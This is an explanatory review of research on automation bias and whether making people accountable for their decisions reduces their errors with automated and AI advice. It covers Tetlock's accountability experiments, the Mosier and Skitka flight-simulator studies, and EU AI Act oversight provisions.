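# Accountability and automation bias: does having to answer for a decision reduce errors made with automated and AI advice?

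## Automation bias, accountability and how the two are measured

Automation bias is the use of an automated aid's output instead of seeking and weighing other information. The aid can be an autopilot, a program that marks suspicious areas on an X-ray, or a language model that recommends one job applicant over another. People use such aids because they are usually right, and stop checking them for the same reason. Psychologists have studied the problem since the early 1990s, at first in aircraft cockpits, and accountability was one of the early remedies they tried. Experimenters tell some participants that they will have to explain their decisions, then look at whether they catch more of the aid's mistakes. Expecting questions could lead people to check before they decide, but those who fear blame may find it safer to follow the aid's recommendation.

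In *Automation Bias*, a study of pilots in computerised cockpits, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues defined the term by the two kinds of error that result. An omission error is a failure to respond to a problem because the aid did not report it. A commission error is following wrong advice from an aid without checking it, or despite contrary evidence.

The standard cockpit example of a commission error comes from a 1992 simulator experiment, described in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026), in which an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Three quarters of the pilots complied, although other instruments contradicted the advice. Only a quarter of those with a traditional checklist made the same mistake. An omission error in the same cockpit would be failing to correct a slow drift in altitude that the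 autopilot does not signal but the altimeter shows. In medicine, radiologists at every level of experience made commission errors, reading mammograms less accurately when an AI system gave them a wrong recommendation. A radiologist makes an omission error by missing a visible tumour that the software did not mark.

In each case contrary evidence was available, which is a requirement for calling an error automation bias. A pilot who follows a wrong instruction when nothing on the panel contradicts it has made a mistake but has not shown automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues also separate people who never look at the contrary evidence from people who look at it and defer to the machine anyway. The difference matters for any remedy, because expecting to explain their decisions might well get the first group to look, but it is much less clear what it would do for people who have looked and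 still think the computer knows better.

The EU's AI Act requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a way that lets human overseers "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on the systems' output, which the official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page calls automation bias. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and law enforcement, as the National Law Review reported, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products such as machinery and lifts, according to CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union*. Awareness is a modest requirement, and an overseer can be aware of automation bias without being accountable to anyone.

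### Accountability and responsibility

Accountability is the expectation that one may have to explain or justify one's conduct to someone else, with possible consequences. Responsibility is the duty to carry out a task, and a person can have it without anyone asking for an explanation. A radiologist is responsible for every scan assigned that day. If a colleague will review ten of those scans next week and ask about them, the radiologist is also accountable.

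Researchers do not always distinguish accountability from responsibility. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) asked 93 people, most of them psychology students, to act as personnel officers and choose applicants using a dashboard that contained planted errors. One group read that European data protection law gives applicants a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions, that participants therefore had to verify the dashboard's assessments, and that they were responsible for the choice. They also read that they would answer questions about their reasoning afterwards. Expecting to answer such questions is accountability by any ordinary definition, including the one Kupfer and colleagues give. Yet they call this the responsibility group, on the grounds that nobody can be accountable for something without first being responsible for it. That may be so, but readers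 who compare experiments by their labels will go wrong, and it is safer to compare what participants read or heard.

People can also be held accountable for different things. Under outcome accountability, the evaluator judges how good the result was. Under process accountability, the evaluator judges how the person reached the decision, whatever the result. A pilot who shuts down the correct engine on a guess would pass an outcome review but fail a process review. Real organisations mostly mix the two (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014, *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*).

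Laboratory experiments separate process from outcome accountability more sharply, but not cleanly. Experimenters usually create process accountability by telling participants they will be interviewed about how they decided. For outcome accountability, they often tell participants that their answers will be compared with a statistical model or with expert judgments, and some experiments add a cash bonus and leave out the interview. The two groups therefore differ both in the standard they face and in whether they expect a conversation with an interested listener or a grade.

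### What an accountability manipulation consists of

An accountability manipulation is an instruction or procedure that makes some participants in an experiment expect to answer for their decisions. Psychologists have used many of them, and the review *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability* covers 266 experiments from articles published between 1970 and 2016. Very few of these experiments seem to have involved a machine. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, looked for accountability studies with automation and found two, but missed at least the pilot study by Mosier and colleagues.

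An older experiment without automation shows the parts of accountability. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 people for their opinions on four political issues, including capital punishment and a nuclear weapons freeze. Before taking a position, accountable participants learned that they would have to explain and justify their opinions to another participant in a taped conversation. Some knew nothing about this person's politics, while others heard that the person was consistently liberal or consistently conservative. Accountable participants also signed their names, supposedly to help match partners but really to make them feel more personally answerable. The comparison group heard nothing about a conversation, and the experimenter told them that nobody could trace their answers, that researchers at another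 institution would do the analysis, and that they should mark their pages with a number they chose themselves.

Each of these details is a choice, and other experimenters have chosen differently.

It matters who will ask for the explanation, because a participant who knows what the listener thinks can simply agree. With an automated aid, the participant would need to know whether the listener trusts the machine, and a manager who bought the system is a very different audience from an accident investigator. Tone also matters. Patil and colleagues observe that changing one or two words turns a polite request for an explanation into a demand, or friendly curiosity into something like a prosecution.

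The accountability manipulation can change a decision only if participants learn of the interview beforehand, while they can still check the gauges. Telling them afterwards can affect only how they defend the decision.

In most laboratory studies, participants face little consequence for justifying a decision badly. Wilkins had 40 students play a hospital scheduling game with a computer partner, and told the accountable half that a subject-matter expert would interview them "to justify your strategies", but named no penalty. Kupfer's participants learned in a debriefing at the end that they would not have to justify anything. A pilot who shuts down the wrong engine faces much more serious consequences. When a laboratory manipulation has no effect, weak stakes are always a possible explanation.

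The instructions to the control group get the least attention, but they may matter as much as anything else here. Kupfer's control group read a neutral description of the dashboard and was not promised anonymity. Wilkins told the control group that a hard-drive failure had made it impossible to record any data, and placed an unplugged drive beside the computer as a prop. Students in a laboratory normally assume that somebody will look at what they do, so Wilkins's instructions took away some of their ordinary accountability. The difference between the groups therefore combines the effect of expecting an interview with the effect of believing that nothing is recorded. This makes an effect easier to find, but it also makes it harder to say what the effect would be in a hospital, where everyone already knows that records exist.

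### Checking that the manipulation worked

An instruction has no effect if participants skim or disbelieve it. Experimenters therefore add a manipulation check, which measures whether participants noticed and believed what they were told. Tetlock and colleagues asked participants directly whether they believed they would be talking to someone and, if so, to whom.

Others are harder to interpret. Kupfer and colleagues asked participants to rate, from 1 to 5, the statement that they had checked the dashboard's assessment because they felt responsible under data protection law. The responsibility group averaged 3.50 and the control group 2.64, a statistically significant difference. But the statement combines a behaviour, a feeling and a legal reason for both, and it omits whether participants expected to face questions, which is what would make them accountable.

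Wilkins asked participants how prepared they were to justify their decisions to an interviewer. The accountable group rated itself slightly lower than the control group, 5.55 against 5.95 on a seven-point scale, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the accountable group played differently, sharing an average of 13.9 staff with the computer partner against 9.25 in the control group. The question therefore probably measured participants' confidence rather than whether the manipulation had worked. People who expect an interview may well feel less ready for it than people who do not.

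Internalized accountability is a person's own reported sense of being answerable, whatever the experimenter said, and is separate from both the instruction and the check. Mosier and colleagues examined it among their pilots alongside the demands imposed by the experiment. It calls for more caution as evidence because the researchers did not assign it at random. A pilot who feels answerable may also be more careful by temperament, and would have checked the instruments anyway.

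### Why a fall in commission errors proves little

In one of Skitka's experiments, described in *Automation*, a report to NASA, students watched gauges and a map on a simulated flight display while an aid prompted them about events. The aid gave no prompt for six of the 100 events. The experimenters counted an omission error on these only if the student did nothing, since even a wrong response showed that the student had noticed something. For six other events, the aid gave a directive that contradicted the gauges or the map, which students knew were always accurate. A response that matched the directive counted as a commission error.

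If accountable participants in such an experiment make fewer commission errors, they may have checked the aid's advice more, or they may just have discounted the aid across the board. Discounting it across the board would lose some of its benefit. In Skitka's experiment, students with the imperfect aid handled an average of 88.67 out of 100 events correctly, compared with 83.68 for students with no aid.

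People can make two kinds of error with advice: overreliance, which is accepting wrong advice, and underreliance, which is rejecting right advice. Discrimination is the ability to tell right advice from wrong, which is different from accepting more or less advice overall. In an invented example, an aid gives 100 yes-or-no recommendations, 80 right and 20 wrong, and three groups of people decide whether to follow them.

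| Group | Right advice followed | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice followed (commission errors) | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not accountable | 72 | 8 | 14 | 6 | 78 |
| Accountable, rejects more of everything | 56 | 24 | 10 | 10 | 66 |
| Accountable, rejects more of the wrong advice only | 72 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 82 |

Both accountable groups made 10 commission errors, compared with 14 in the group that was not accountable. An experimenter who counted only these errors would conclude that accountability helped both groups equally. But the group that became warier of all recommendations rejected 16 more correct ones in order to avoid 4 wrong ones, so it made 12 fewer correct decisions than the group that was not accountable.

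A simple measure of discrimination is the gap between how often people follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice. In the group without accountability, the gap is 20 percentage points (90% of right advice against 70% of wrong). In the group that became warier of all advice, it is still 20 points (70% against 50%). Discrimination improved only in the group that rejected more wrong advice but no more right advice, where the gap is 40 points (90% against 50%).

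General wariness could still be worthwhile where one error does more harm than the other. At these numbers, it reduces total harm if a commission error is more than four times as harmful as rejecting good advice, which some might argue is the case in cancer screening. Even then, people who reject more advice, both good and bad, have not become better at spotting the aid's mistakes.

Counting correct decisions does not solve the problem on its own. Someone who accepted all 100 recommendations without reading them would get 80 decisions right, two more than the group without accountability, while making no distinction between correct and incorrect recommendations.

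In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) measured all four outcomes in 240 people who judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. Participants received advice from a language model that had seen the photographs and specifications and was right on 75% of trials. They did not have to justify their judgments. The four groups differed only in how much they saw of the model's separate assessments and its explanations.

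Participants overrode the advice on 30.5% of trials. They overrode correct advice on 20.8% of all trials and incorrect advice on 9.7%, so more than two-thirds of overrides rejected correct advice. They rejected about 28% of the correct advice and 39% of the incorrect advice, a gap of only 11 points. They were right on about 64% of trials, and would have been right on 75% if they had always followed the advice.

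People shown the fullest display made the correct decision 66.9% of the time, compared with 61.8% for those shown the barest. They followed more of the correct advice (77.4% versus 67.8%) but rejected less of the incorrect advice (35.4% versus 43.8%). Mostly, they just agreed with the aid more often, which raises the share of correct decisions when the aid is right three times in four.

Even these figures don't show how many errors the advice caused. Participants saw the advice together with the car and gave a single answer, so some of the wrong answers that matched the model's were probably mistakes they would have made alone. To separate those mistakes from errors caused by the advice, an experimenter needs a group that works without the aid, or a judgment from each participant before the advice appears.

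## What psychology experiments show about having to justify a judgment

The first psychologists to try accountability as a remedy for automation bias took the idea from Philip Tetlock, who spent much of the 1980s studying how people make judgments when they expect to have to defend them. Most psychologists then described people as cognitive misers, who save effort by using rules of thumb and so make predictable errors. Tetlock pointed out that people outside the laboratory almost always have to answer to somebody, and asked whether participants in experiments would still make these errors if they did too.

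### Errors that accountability reduced

One of these errors is the primacy effect, in which early evidence counts for more than late evidence. In a 1983 experiment, Tetlock gave participants the evidence from a criminal case and asked how likely it was that the defendant was guilty. Some read the incriminating evidence first and others read it last. Participants who did not expect to justify their answer thought the defendant more likely to be guilty when the incriminating evidence came first. Among those who knew from the start that they would have to justify it, the order made no difference. They also remembered more of the evidence, according to Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*. Participants who were told only after reading the evidence that they would have to justify their answer showed the primacy effect as strongly as those who did not expect to justify it. Accountability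 therefore seems to have changed how people read the evidence. If it had only made them more careful about what they said, a late warning could have worked too.

Tetlock's 1985 experiment tested the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain what people do by their character and overlook their situation. In a Carleton College classroom exercise that shows how psychologists test for this error, students read an exam essay for or against school vouchers and guess what its writer believes. The instructor had told the writer which side to defend, so the essay is very poor evidence of the writer's opinion, yet readers tend to assume the writer agrees with it. Tetlock's essays were about affirmative action, and only some of the writers had chosen their side. Participants who knew before reading that they would have to justify their impressions made more allowance for the writers who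 had no choice. Again, telling them after they had read the essay did not help.

In 1987, Tetlock and Kim asked people to predict how others had answered a personality test. Unlike in the two experiments above, the experimenters could check these predictions. Accountable participants made more accurate predictions and had a more realistic idea of how often they were right. This is probably the most encouraging early result for anyone hoping to reduce errors made with a machine.

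### Agreeing with the audience, thinking harder and digging in

In another of Tetlock's 1983 experiments, participants expected to justify their views on social issues to a liberal, a conservative or someone whose politics they did not know, or did not expect to justify them at all. Those who knew the listener's politics shifted their views toward the listener's, while those who expected a listener of unknown politics thought about the issues in a more complex way.

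Tetlock and colleagues repeated this in their 1989 experiment and also varied when people wrote down their thoughts. Everyone knew from the start whether they would have to justify their opinions, but half wrote down their thoughts before marking their positions on a scale and half did so afterwards. Two coders then scored the thoughts from 1 to 7 for integrative complexity, a measure of how many sides of an issue a person recognises and how well the person connects them. Only calling capital punishment barbaric scores 1. Worrying both about vicious crimes and about executing the innocent scores 3, and explaining how one's view depends on whose side one takes scores 5.

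| Expected listener | Complexity, thoughts written first | Complexity, position taken first | Liberalism of position (1 to 7), thoughts written first | Liberalism of position (1 to 7), position taken first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Politics unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

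Tetlock and colleagues found three responses to accountability in these results. People who know what the audience thinks move towards its view. People who do not know cannot do this, so they try to anticipate objections, which Tetlock calls pre-emptive self-criticism. People who have already taken a position use their thinking to defend it. This explains the second column of the table, where all three accountable groups had simpler thoughts than the group that expected no conversation. Having taken a position in private made people's thoughts simpler only if they expected to defend it to someone.

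The effects are not large. Even the most thoughtful group scored about 2 on average, below the score for clearly recognizing that an issue has two sides. Political opinions can't be scored as right or wrong, so the experiment shows that people thought differently but not that they judged better.

People moved towards the audience's view when they had time to think first, but those who marked their positions straight away hardly moved. This contradicted Tetlock and colleagues' expectation that the shift would be a lazy, almost automatic response. Participants seem to have used the time to imagine how the other person saw the issue and partly come round to it. Some agreement is more superficial. In an interview with Beck (2017), Tetlock described "elastic-band shifts", in which people move towards the audience and snap back once it has gone. A temporary shift of opinion may do little harm,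 but an operator who follows an aid's wrong advice to please a manager has already acted on it by the time the manager leaves.

Accountability can also affect which evidence professionals stress in their own field. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting about an advertisement, with real account managers, researchers and creative staff from several agencies. Accountability sometimes led them to stress whatever information was acceptable to the people they felt they answered to, rather than the most accurate information. Those people differed between departments.

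People who have to defend an earlier decision can waste resources by sticking to it. Tetlock and colleagues cite a 1979 experiment by Fox and Staw, in which decision makers chose whether to put more resources into a failing policy. They committed the most when their jobs were insecure and they had to answer to a sceptical board. The board did not restrain them because they faced it only after making the original choice, when admitting the mistake had become the riskier option.

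### When thinking harder makes judgment worse

Even when accountability makes people think harder, they do not always judge better. Tetlock and Boettger showed this with the dilution effect, in which useless information weakens the influence of useful information. They asked 160 undergraduates to predict the grades of a student called Robert. Some learned only how many hours a week Robert studied, either 3 or 31. Others also learned that he was cheerful, played tennis a few times a month and had never dated anyone for longer than two months. In a pretest, at least 80% of people had rated each of these extra details useless for predicting grades. Tetlock and Boettger told participants that they did not have to use the information, and that they should predict the university's average grade of 3.0 if none of it was useful.

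Half the participants expected a taped interview about the information they had used, and the other half were told that not even the experimenter would know their answers. When participants were given only the number of hours Robert studied, the two groups made similar predictions, on average 0.62 grade points away from 3.0 for accountable participants and 0.58 for the others. The useless details reduced this distance to 0.32 for participants who were not accountable and to 0.11 for those who were, so the hours Robert studied hardly affected the accountable group's predictions.

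The accountable participants' written thoughts suggest that they were trying too hard. One decided that a student who had never dated anyone for long must be emotionally unstable and would therefore get poor grades. Another took cheerfulness as a sign of superficiality. Caution explains the result less well. A prediction near the average is easy to defend, but accountable participants were no more cautious than the others when they had only the study hours. When Tetlock and Boettger gave further good reasons to expect high or low grades, accountable participants made more extreme predictions than the others, 0.78 points from the average compared with 0.67.

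Another group in the same experiment received information that conflicted with the study hours, such as that a student who studied 31 hours a week found most courses boring. Good judges should moderate their predictions more for this information than for useless details such as those about tennis. Participants who were not accountable did, predicting 0.175 points from the average with the conflicting information and 0.32 with the useless details. Accountable participants hardly distinguished the two, at 0.075 and 0.11. In the terms used for automated advice, accountability made participants respond more to both kinds of information, while their discrimination between them, if anything, got worse. The same participants also judged how likely a therapy patient was to be a child abuser, and useless details again moderated the predictions of accountable participants more than those of the others.

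People do not usually mention a detail like tennis unless it matters, so participants preparing for an interview might reasonably have assumed that the experimenter included it for a reason. The instructions warned against that assumption, but perhaps not strongly enough. Automated aids encourage the same assumption. A screen with twelve indicators suggests that all twelve are worth looking at, and an operator who expects questions may feel obliged to have an opinion about each.

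Results in both directions are common in this field, as Aleksovska and colleagues' 2019 review of five decades of experiments shows. In the National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011), Tetlock and Barbara Mellers discussed the failures of American intelligence agencies before the Iraq war and warned that accountability "is no panacea". They wanted agencies to test any new form of accountability in controlled field trials before relying on it.

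### The conditions under which accountability helps

Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock tried to explain the mixed results in a 1999 review, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*. They concluded that accountability is most likely to produce careful, self-critical thought when people learn about it before forming an opinion and do not know the audience's views. They argued that the audience should also want an accurate answer, care more about how people decide than about the result, know the subject reasonably well and have a legitimate reason for asking.

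People who are told early that they will have to justify a judgment do not yet have an opinion to defend, and if they do not know the audience's views, they cannot simply adopt them. An audience that cares about accuracy, rather than mainly speed or loyalty, gives people a reason to get the answer right. The audience also has to know the subject, because a listener who cannot tell good reasons from bad ones will accept "the computer recommended it" as an explanation. People who think the questions are none of the audience's business may resent them and stop trying. Separate experiments test whether asking people about their method works better than judging them by their results.

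These conditions are hard to meet. Wilkins points out that outside the laboratory, people usually know who will judge them, such as managers or voters, and often know what those people want. For example, a nurse who has attended the hospital's presentation of its new diagnostic software knows what management thinks of it.

Lerner and Tetlock also thought that accountability reduces only some kinds of error. It can help people who were not paying enough attention or had ignored some of the evidence, but it cannot teach them a statistical rule they never learned. It can also make things worse when the error comes from using too much information, as with Robert's tennis. Automation bias often seems to be the kind of error that accountability can reduce, because a pilot who follows an aid's wrong instruction while the gauges contradict it usually knows how to read the gauges.

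Lu, Miazek and Bocian (2025), in *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias*, found that accountability did not reduce people's tendency to judge wrongdoers more kindly when they themselves benefit from the wrongdoing. They had expected accountability to correct this bias, partly because earlier research had found that telling people they would be interviewed later removed a similar bias in favour of people they like.

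In one experiment, 967 Americans typed out tongue twisters online for a small bonus and then learned that they had made about twice as many mistakes as another participant. A "decider", actually a computer program, fined them either more than the other participant, which seemed fair, or less. Participants rated the unfair decider as slightly more moral than the fair one (4.33 against 4.13 on a seven-point scale). Having to justify the rating in writing did not significantly change this gap.

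Lu and colleagues then tried a stronger manipulation. They had 644 people read short stories about transgressions such as cheating and bribery, and half of the participants expected a recorded interview about their ratings. Transgressors whose actions served the reader's interests scored 3.10 for moral character, while other transgressors scored 2.73. Expecting an interview again had no significant effect. In a later experiment with 641 people, it made no difference whether participants expected to be asked how they had reached their judgments or how accurate those judgments were.

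Four of the studies involved accountability, but one of them made everybody accountable and compared two kinds of instruction, so only the other three provide evidence against accountability. Even in those three, the contrast between the accountable and control groups was weaker than it sounds. When 644 people rated how far they expected to explain themselves to an experimenter, the accountable group averaged 5.50 out of 7. The control group, which had heard nothing about an interview, averaged 4.61, above the midpoint marked "I am not sure". The participants were also recruited through an online platform and took part from home, so they may well have assumed that nothing would happen to them if they gave poor reasons.

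Lu and colleagues also suggest an explanation that would matter more for automated aids: people do not notice that self-interest is affecting their judgment, so when they have to explain it, they give respectable reasons and change nothing. Telling participants about the bias removed it in the first study, but not when the researchers tried this again with the short stories. If people also do not notice how much they rely on an aid, they may give an interviewer a sensible-sounding account of why its advice was convincing. However, someone who suspects that an aid is wrong can often check, whereas there is no instrument for checking a moral rating.

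### Sharing a task with a machine

The automation researchers also borrowed the idea of diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to feel less personally responsible for acting when others could act too. The classic demonstration is a 1968 experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané. Students sat in separate rooms, talking over an intercom, when one of them appeared to have a seizure. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening. Students in the larger group could suppose that someone else was already helping.

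In later experiments on social loafing, people also clapped and shouted less loudly in a group than alone, particularly when nobody could tell how much noise each person was making. Making individual contributions identifiable reduced the loafing, which suggested that accountability might too.

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka extended this reasoning to computers. They suggested that people may treat an automated aid as another member of the team, often a more capable one, and leave the monitoring to it. An operator who does this will make omission errors. Telling operators to expect questions about missed problems might then help, because they will have to answer for what the aid missed.

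The analogy is plausible but imperfect. A computer cannot share the blame afterwards as four other students on an intercom can, although its manufacturer might. People also have good reason to check a reliable aid less often, because checking takes time and rarely finds anything. An operator who looks at the altimeter less after the autopilot has worked faultlessly for months may feel as responsible as ever. To show diffusion of responsibility, an experimenter would need to find that people feel less responsible with the aid and that this feeling, rather than the aid's good record, explains why they check less.

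### Predictions for users of automated aids

Tetlock's theory predicts that having to justify decisions will affect users of an automated aid differently depending on the audience. Users who learn beforehand that they will have to justify their decisions, and who don't know what the listener thinks of the aid, should check the instruments more. They should make fewer omission errors because they look at the instruments even when the aid is silent, and fewer commission errors because they compare its advice with the instruments. They should also be better at telling right advice from wrong, provided that the instruments are clear. When the other evidence is ambiguous or mostly irrelevant, the dilution experiment suggests that users would find reasons to doubt correct advice.

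If users believe the person they answer to trusts the aid, they should agree with it more. They would accept more of its advice, both right and wrong, so commission errors would rise, and there is no reason to expect users to get better at telling right advice from wrong. Answering to someone who distrusts computers should have the opposite effect. Omission errors are harder to predict. Users might take the aid's silence as a sign that nothing is wrong and agree with that too. But if they miss problems because they have left the monitoring to the aid, as the idea of diffusion of responsibility suggests, then even a boss who trusts the aid could make them more alert by asking about missed problems.

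The tendency to defend a position also complicates a common method in research on advice, in which participants answer before they see the aid's answer. Accountable participants may then defend their first answer even when the aid is right. Those who have just accepted the aid's recommendation may defend that instead, and both groups would give an interviewer confident reasons.

Even if an experimenter doesn't reveal what the listener thinks, participants may still guess. Students who test a computer aid for the people who built it could easily assume that the builders believe it works. Some participants may also follow the aid without considering what the listener prefers, because they expect less blame for a mistake the computer also made.

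## Flight-simulation experiments with students

Mosier and Skitka tested many of their ideas about automation on undergraduates, who flew a simple simulated aircraft for course credit. Students are easier to recruit than airline pilots, and an experimenter can train them all the same way from scratch. But they lack a pilot's years of experience with automated aids that almost never fail, so they may not treat an aid as a pilot would.

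### The task

The students' screen had four parts. In the top right, the student used a joystick throughout the flight to keep a drifting circle lined up with a symbol for the aircraft. This task took more attention than any other. In the bottom right, a pink square representing the aircraft moved across a map. When it reached a red or blue triangle, the student had to press a button of the same colour, as if radioing the aircraft's position to a tower. In the bottom left was a set of gauges. If one entered its red zone, the student had to press the button for that gauge, and if three did so at once, a single reset button. The student had ten seconds to respond before a gauge returned to normal on its own.

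The automated aid, in the top left, announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told students that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, but that the gauges and the map were always accurate.

The joystick is probably essential to the experiment. According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), people become complacent about automation when manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. A student who only had to watch the gauges would have had little reason to leave them to the aid.

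### Errors with and without the aid

In the baseline experiment in Skitka's NASA report, nobody was accountable. Eighty students practised for ten minutes and then made eight flights of just over eight minutes each, half of them with the aid and half without. The aid failed to announce six of the flights' 100 events and gave a wrong directive on six others.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed an average of 0.18 (3%). The F statistic, which compares the difference between groups with the variation within them, was 44.32, and about 4 would have been enough for statistical significance. The groups differed by about one and a half standard deviations, a very large effect for a psychology experiment.

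Students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, or 65%. One student followed none, and 23% followed all six. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, overstates this result by describing the students as almost always following the aid's wrong directives.

Even so, students did better overall with the aid, and the averages in the report show why. Students without the aid received no prompts, so their figures in this table are for the same moments in the flight. Some of the figures are derived from the others by subtraction.

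| What the aid did | Number of events | Average correct with the aid | Average correct without the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a correct prompt | 88 | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Gave no prompt | 6 | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| Gave a wrong directive | 6 | 2.08 | about 6 |
| All events | 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

With the aid, students gave about 11 more correct responses where it was right, about 2 fewer where it was silent and about 4 fewer where it was wrong, a net gain of 5. When the study appeared in a journal, Aviation Today wrote in *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) that the difference in performance with and without the aid should cause alarm about cockpit design. This may be right if the missed events are engine failures, because one of those could outweigh any number of late radio calls. But without the aid, these students would have done worse on the task as a whole.

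The 3% miss rate also makes the students who flew without the aid look more accurate than they were. They got only 82% of the 88 ordinary events right. An ordinary event required the correct button, whereas any response to the six unannounced events counted as noticing. The same rule applied to both groups, so the comparison between them is still fair, but the 3% rate does not mean that people watching gauges unaided are nearly perfect.

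Students followed two in three of the aid's wrong directives, but not because they thought it infallible. Afterwards they estimated, on average, that it had announced 81% of events and that 82% of its directives had been right, when the true figure was 94% for both. All of them also remembered that the gauges were always accurate.

Students who believed a larger share of the aid's directives were wrong made fewer commission errors (a correlation of −0.44) and fewer omission errors (−0.35). One passage in Skitka's report states the reverse, but the correlations are clearly negative.

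The questionnaire also asked whether the aid had let students off-load responsibility for the gauges and waypoints. Agreement correlated 0.66 with commission errors and 0.44 with omission errors. Skitka took this as support for diffusion of responsibility, but the evidence is weak. Students answered only after flying, and one who had stopped watching the gauges for any reason would naturally agree that the aid had taken over that job. Believing that the aid improved one's accuracy correlated similarly with commission errors (0.59), so perhaps the students who made more of these errors just thought the aid was useful and used it.

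Students with the aid also did not use the attention they saved for anything else. They were not significantly better at tracking the circle, and they found the experiment just as difficult as students without the aid did.

### Failing to look or choosing to believe the aid

The baseline experiment recorded which buttons students pressed, but not what they looked at. A student who followed a wrong directive may never have checked the gauges, or may have read them and trusted the aid anyway. Skitka calls the first explanation short-circuited analysis and the second discounting. People like short cuts, as Skitka told Aviation Today, which could explain the first. According to the magazine, people also tend to obey authority, and many regard a computer as an authority smarter than they are, which could explain the second.

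People may favour the computer because they have not looked at the gauges or because they discount what the gauges show. Accountability seems more likely to help those who have not looked, so it matters which explanation is right. Skitka tried to separate the two with three written scenarios that included both the aid's advice and the contrary gauge readings. Since nobody could overlook the readings, people who still favoured the computer would have to be discounting them.

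In one scenario, 70 students imagined flying a twin-engine airliner when they heard a bang and smelled smoke. The computer reported a fire in engine 1 and recommended shutting it down, but the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. Each student decided which engine to shut down in 18 versions of this story, which varied the stated reliability of the computer and of the gauges (50%, 80% or 90% for each) and the distance to the nearest airport.

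Skitka scored each choice as +1 for following the computer and −1 for following the gauges. The average was 0.01, so the students showed no overall preference for the computer. Most students followed whichever source was more reliable, near an airport or far from one.

The individual scores clustered around −0.33 and +0.33, which Skitka interpreted as a sign that some people systematically prefer gauges and others prefer computers. A simpler explanation would be that students followed the more reliable source and differed only in which one they habitually chose when the two were equally reliable. The sources were equally reliable in 6 of the 18 versions, the computer was better in 6 and the gauges were better in 6. A student who always followed the better source and chose the computer in every tie would follow the computer 12 times and the gauges 6 times, for an average of exactly +0.33.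 One who chose the gauges in every tie would average −0.33.

The other scenarios concerned a car with a possibly overheating engine (69 students) and a nuclear reactor with a possible coolant failure (61 students). Again, students showed no overall preference for the computer, with averages of −0.01 and 0.04. In each of the three studies, a different personality trait was weakly associated with following the computer. The questionnaires covered so many traits that these may well be chance findings.

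Skitka concluded that people make commission errors mainly because they fail to look, and that commission and omission errors are both failures of vigilance. The evidence points that way, especially since students in the flight task also knew that the gauges were always right, so anyone who had read a gauge had no good reason to prefer the aid. But the written scenarios cannot rule out that some students saw a gauge while flying and discounted it. Someone who reads "80%" next to "90%" has a simple rule and plenty of time to apply it, whereas a student with one hand on a joystick may only glimpse a gauge and not be sure enough of the reading to contradict the computer.

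Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick gave a more mixed explanation when they published their accountability experiment in 2000. They still attributed omission errors to lapses in vigilance, but they thought commission errors happened partly because people did not seek other information and partly because they discounted it in favour of the aid.

### A preference for doing something

The car and reactor scenarios tested another explanation, that students followed the aid's wrong directives because they generally prefer acting to doing nothing, whether or not a computer is involved. In the flight task, those directives were always to press something, while the gauges usually indicated that students should do nothing.

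For half the students in the reactor scenario, the computer recommended an emergency shutdown while the gauges showed nothing wrong. For the other half, the gauges indicated overheating while the computer reported no problem. When the computer recommended the shutdown, the average score was 0.36, meaning that students followed the computer in 68% of their choices. When the gauges implied a shutdown, the average was −0.38, meaning that they followed the gauges in 69%. Students therefore shut the reactor down about two times in three, whether the computer or the gauges had raised the alarm. They were even more willing to shut it down when, in the story, an overheating reactor could release radioactivity.

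In the car scenario, students preferred to pull over in a safe neighbourhood, whichever source told them to, but this preference disappeared in a dangerous one.

These results make the 65% commission rate harder to interpret. A student in the flight task who was unsure about a directive may have reasoned that an unnecessary press did little harm, while missing a real event was a mistake. Some of what the experimenters counted as obedience to a machine could have been ordinary caution. To measure how much, they would have needed an aid that sometimes wrongly told students to do nothing when the gauges called for action, as in half of the car and reactor scenarios.

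A preference for action could also limit the effect of accountability. Students who expect to be questioned may worry more about explaining a missed event than an unnecessary button press. They would then make fewer omission errors, because they would watch the gauges more closely for unannounced events, but no fewer commission errors, because they would still follow doubtful directives to be safe.

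### A second person and an order to check

The group also used students to test remedies other than accountability. In another experiment in the NASA report, 144 students flew four flights each, either alone or in pairs. In the pairs, the co-pilot helped watch for events while working through a sheet of multiplication problems. The experimenters told some crews that they could check the aid's directives against the gauges and map, and told others that they must. They told a third set of crews that they must check, and also taught them about omission and commission errors and how to prevent them. Half of all crews also saw the word "Verify" next to each directive.

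The instructions, the "Verify" prompt and the presence of a co-pilot had no significant effect on omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of 6. Commission errors averaged 3.84 among crews told they could check, 3.31 among those told they must, and 2.59 among those taught about the errors. Only the last group differed significantly from the others. The prompt and the co-pilot had no significant effect on commission errors either.

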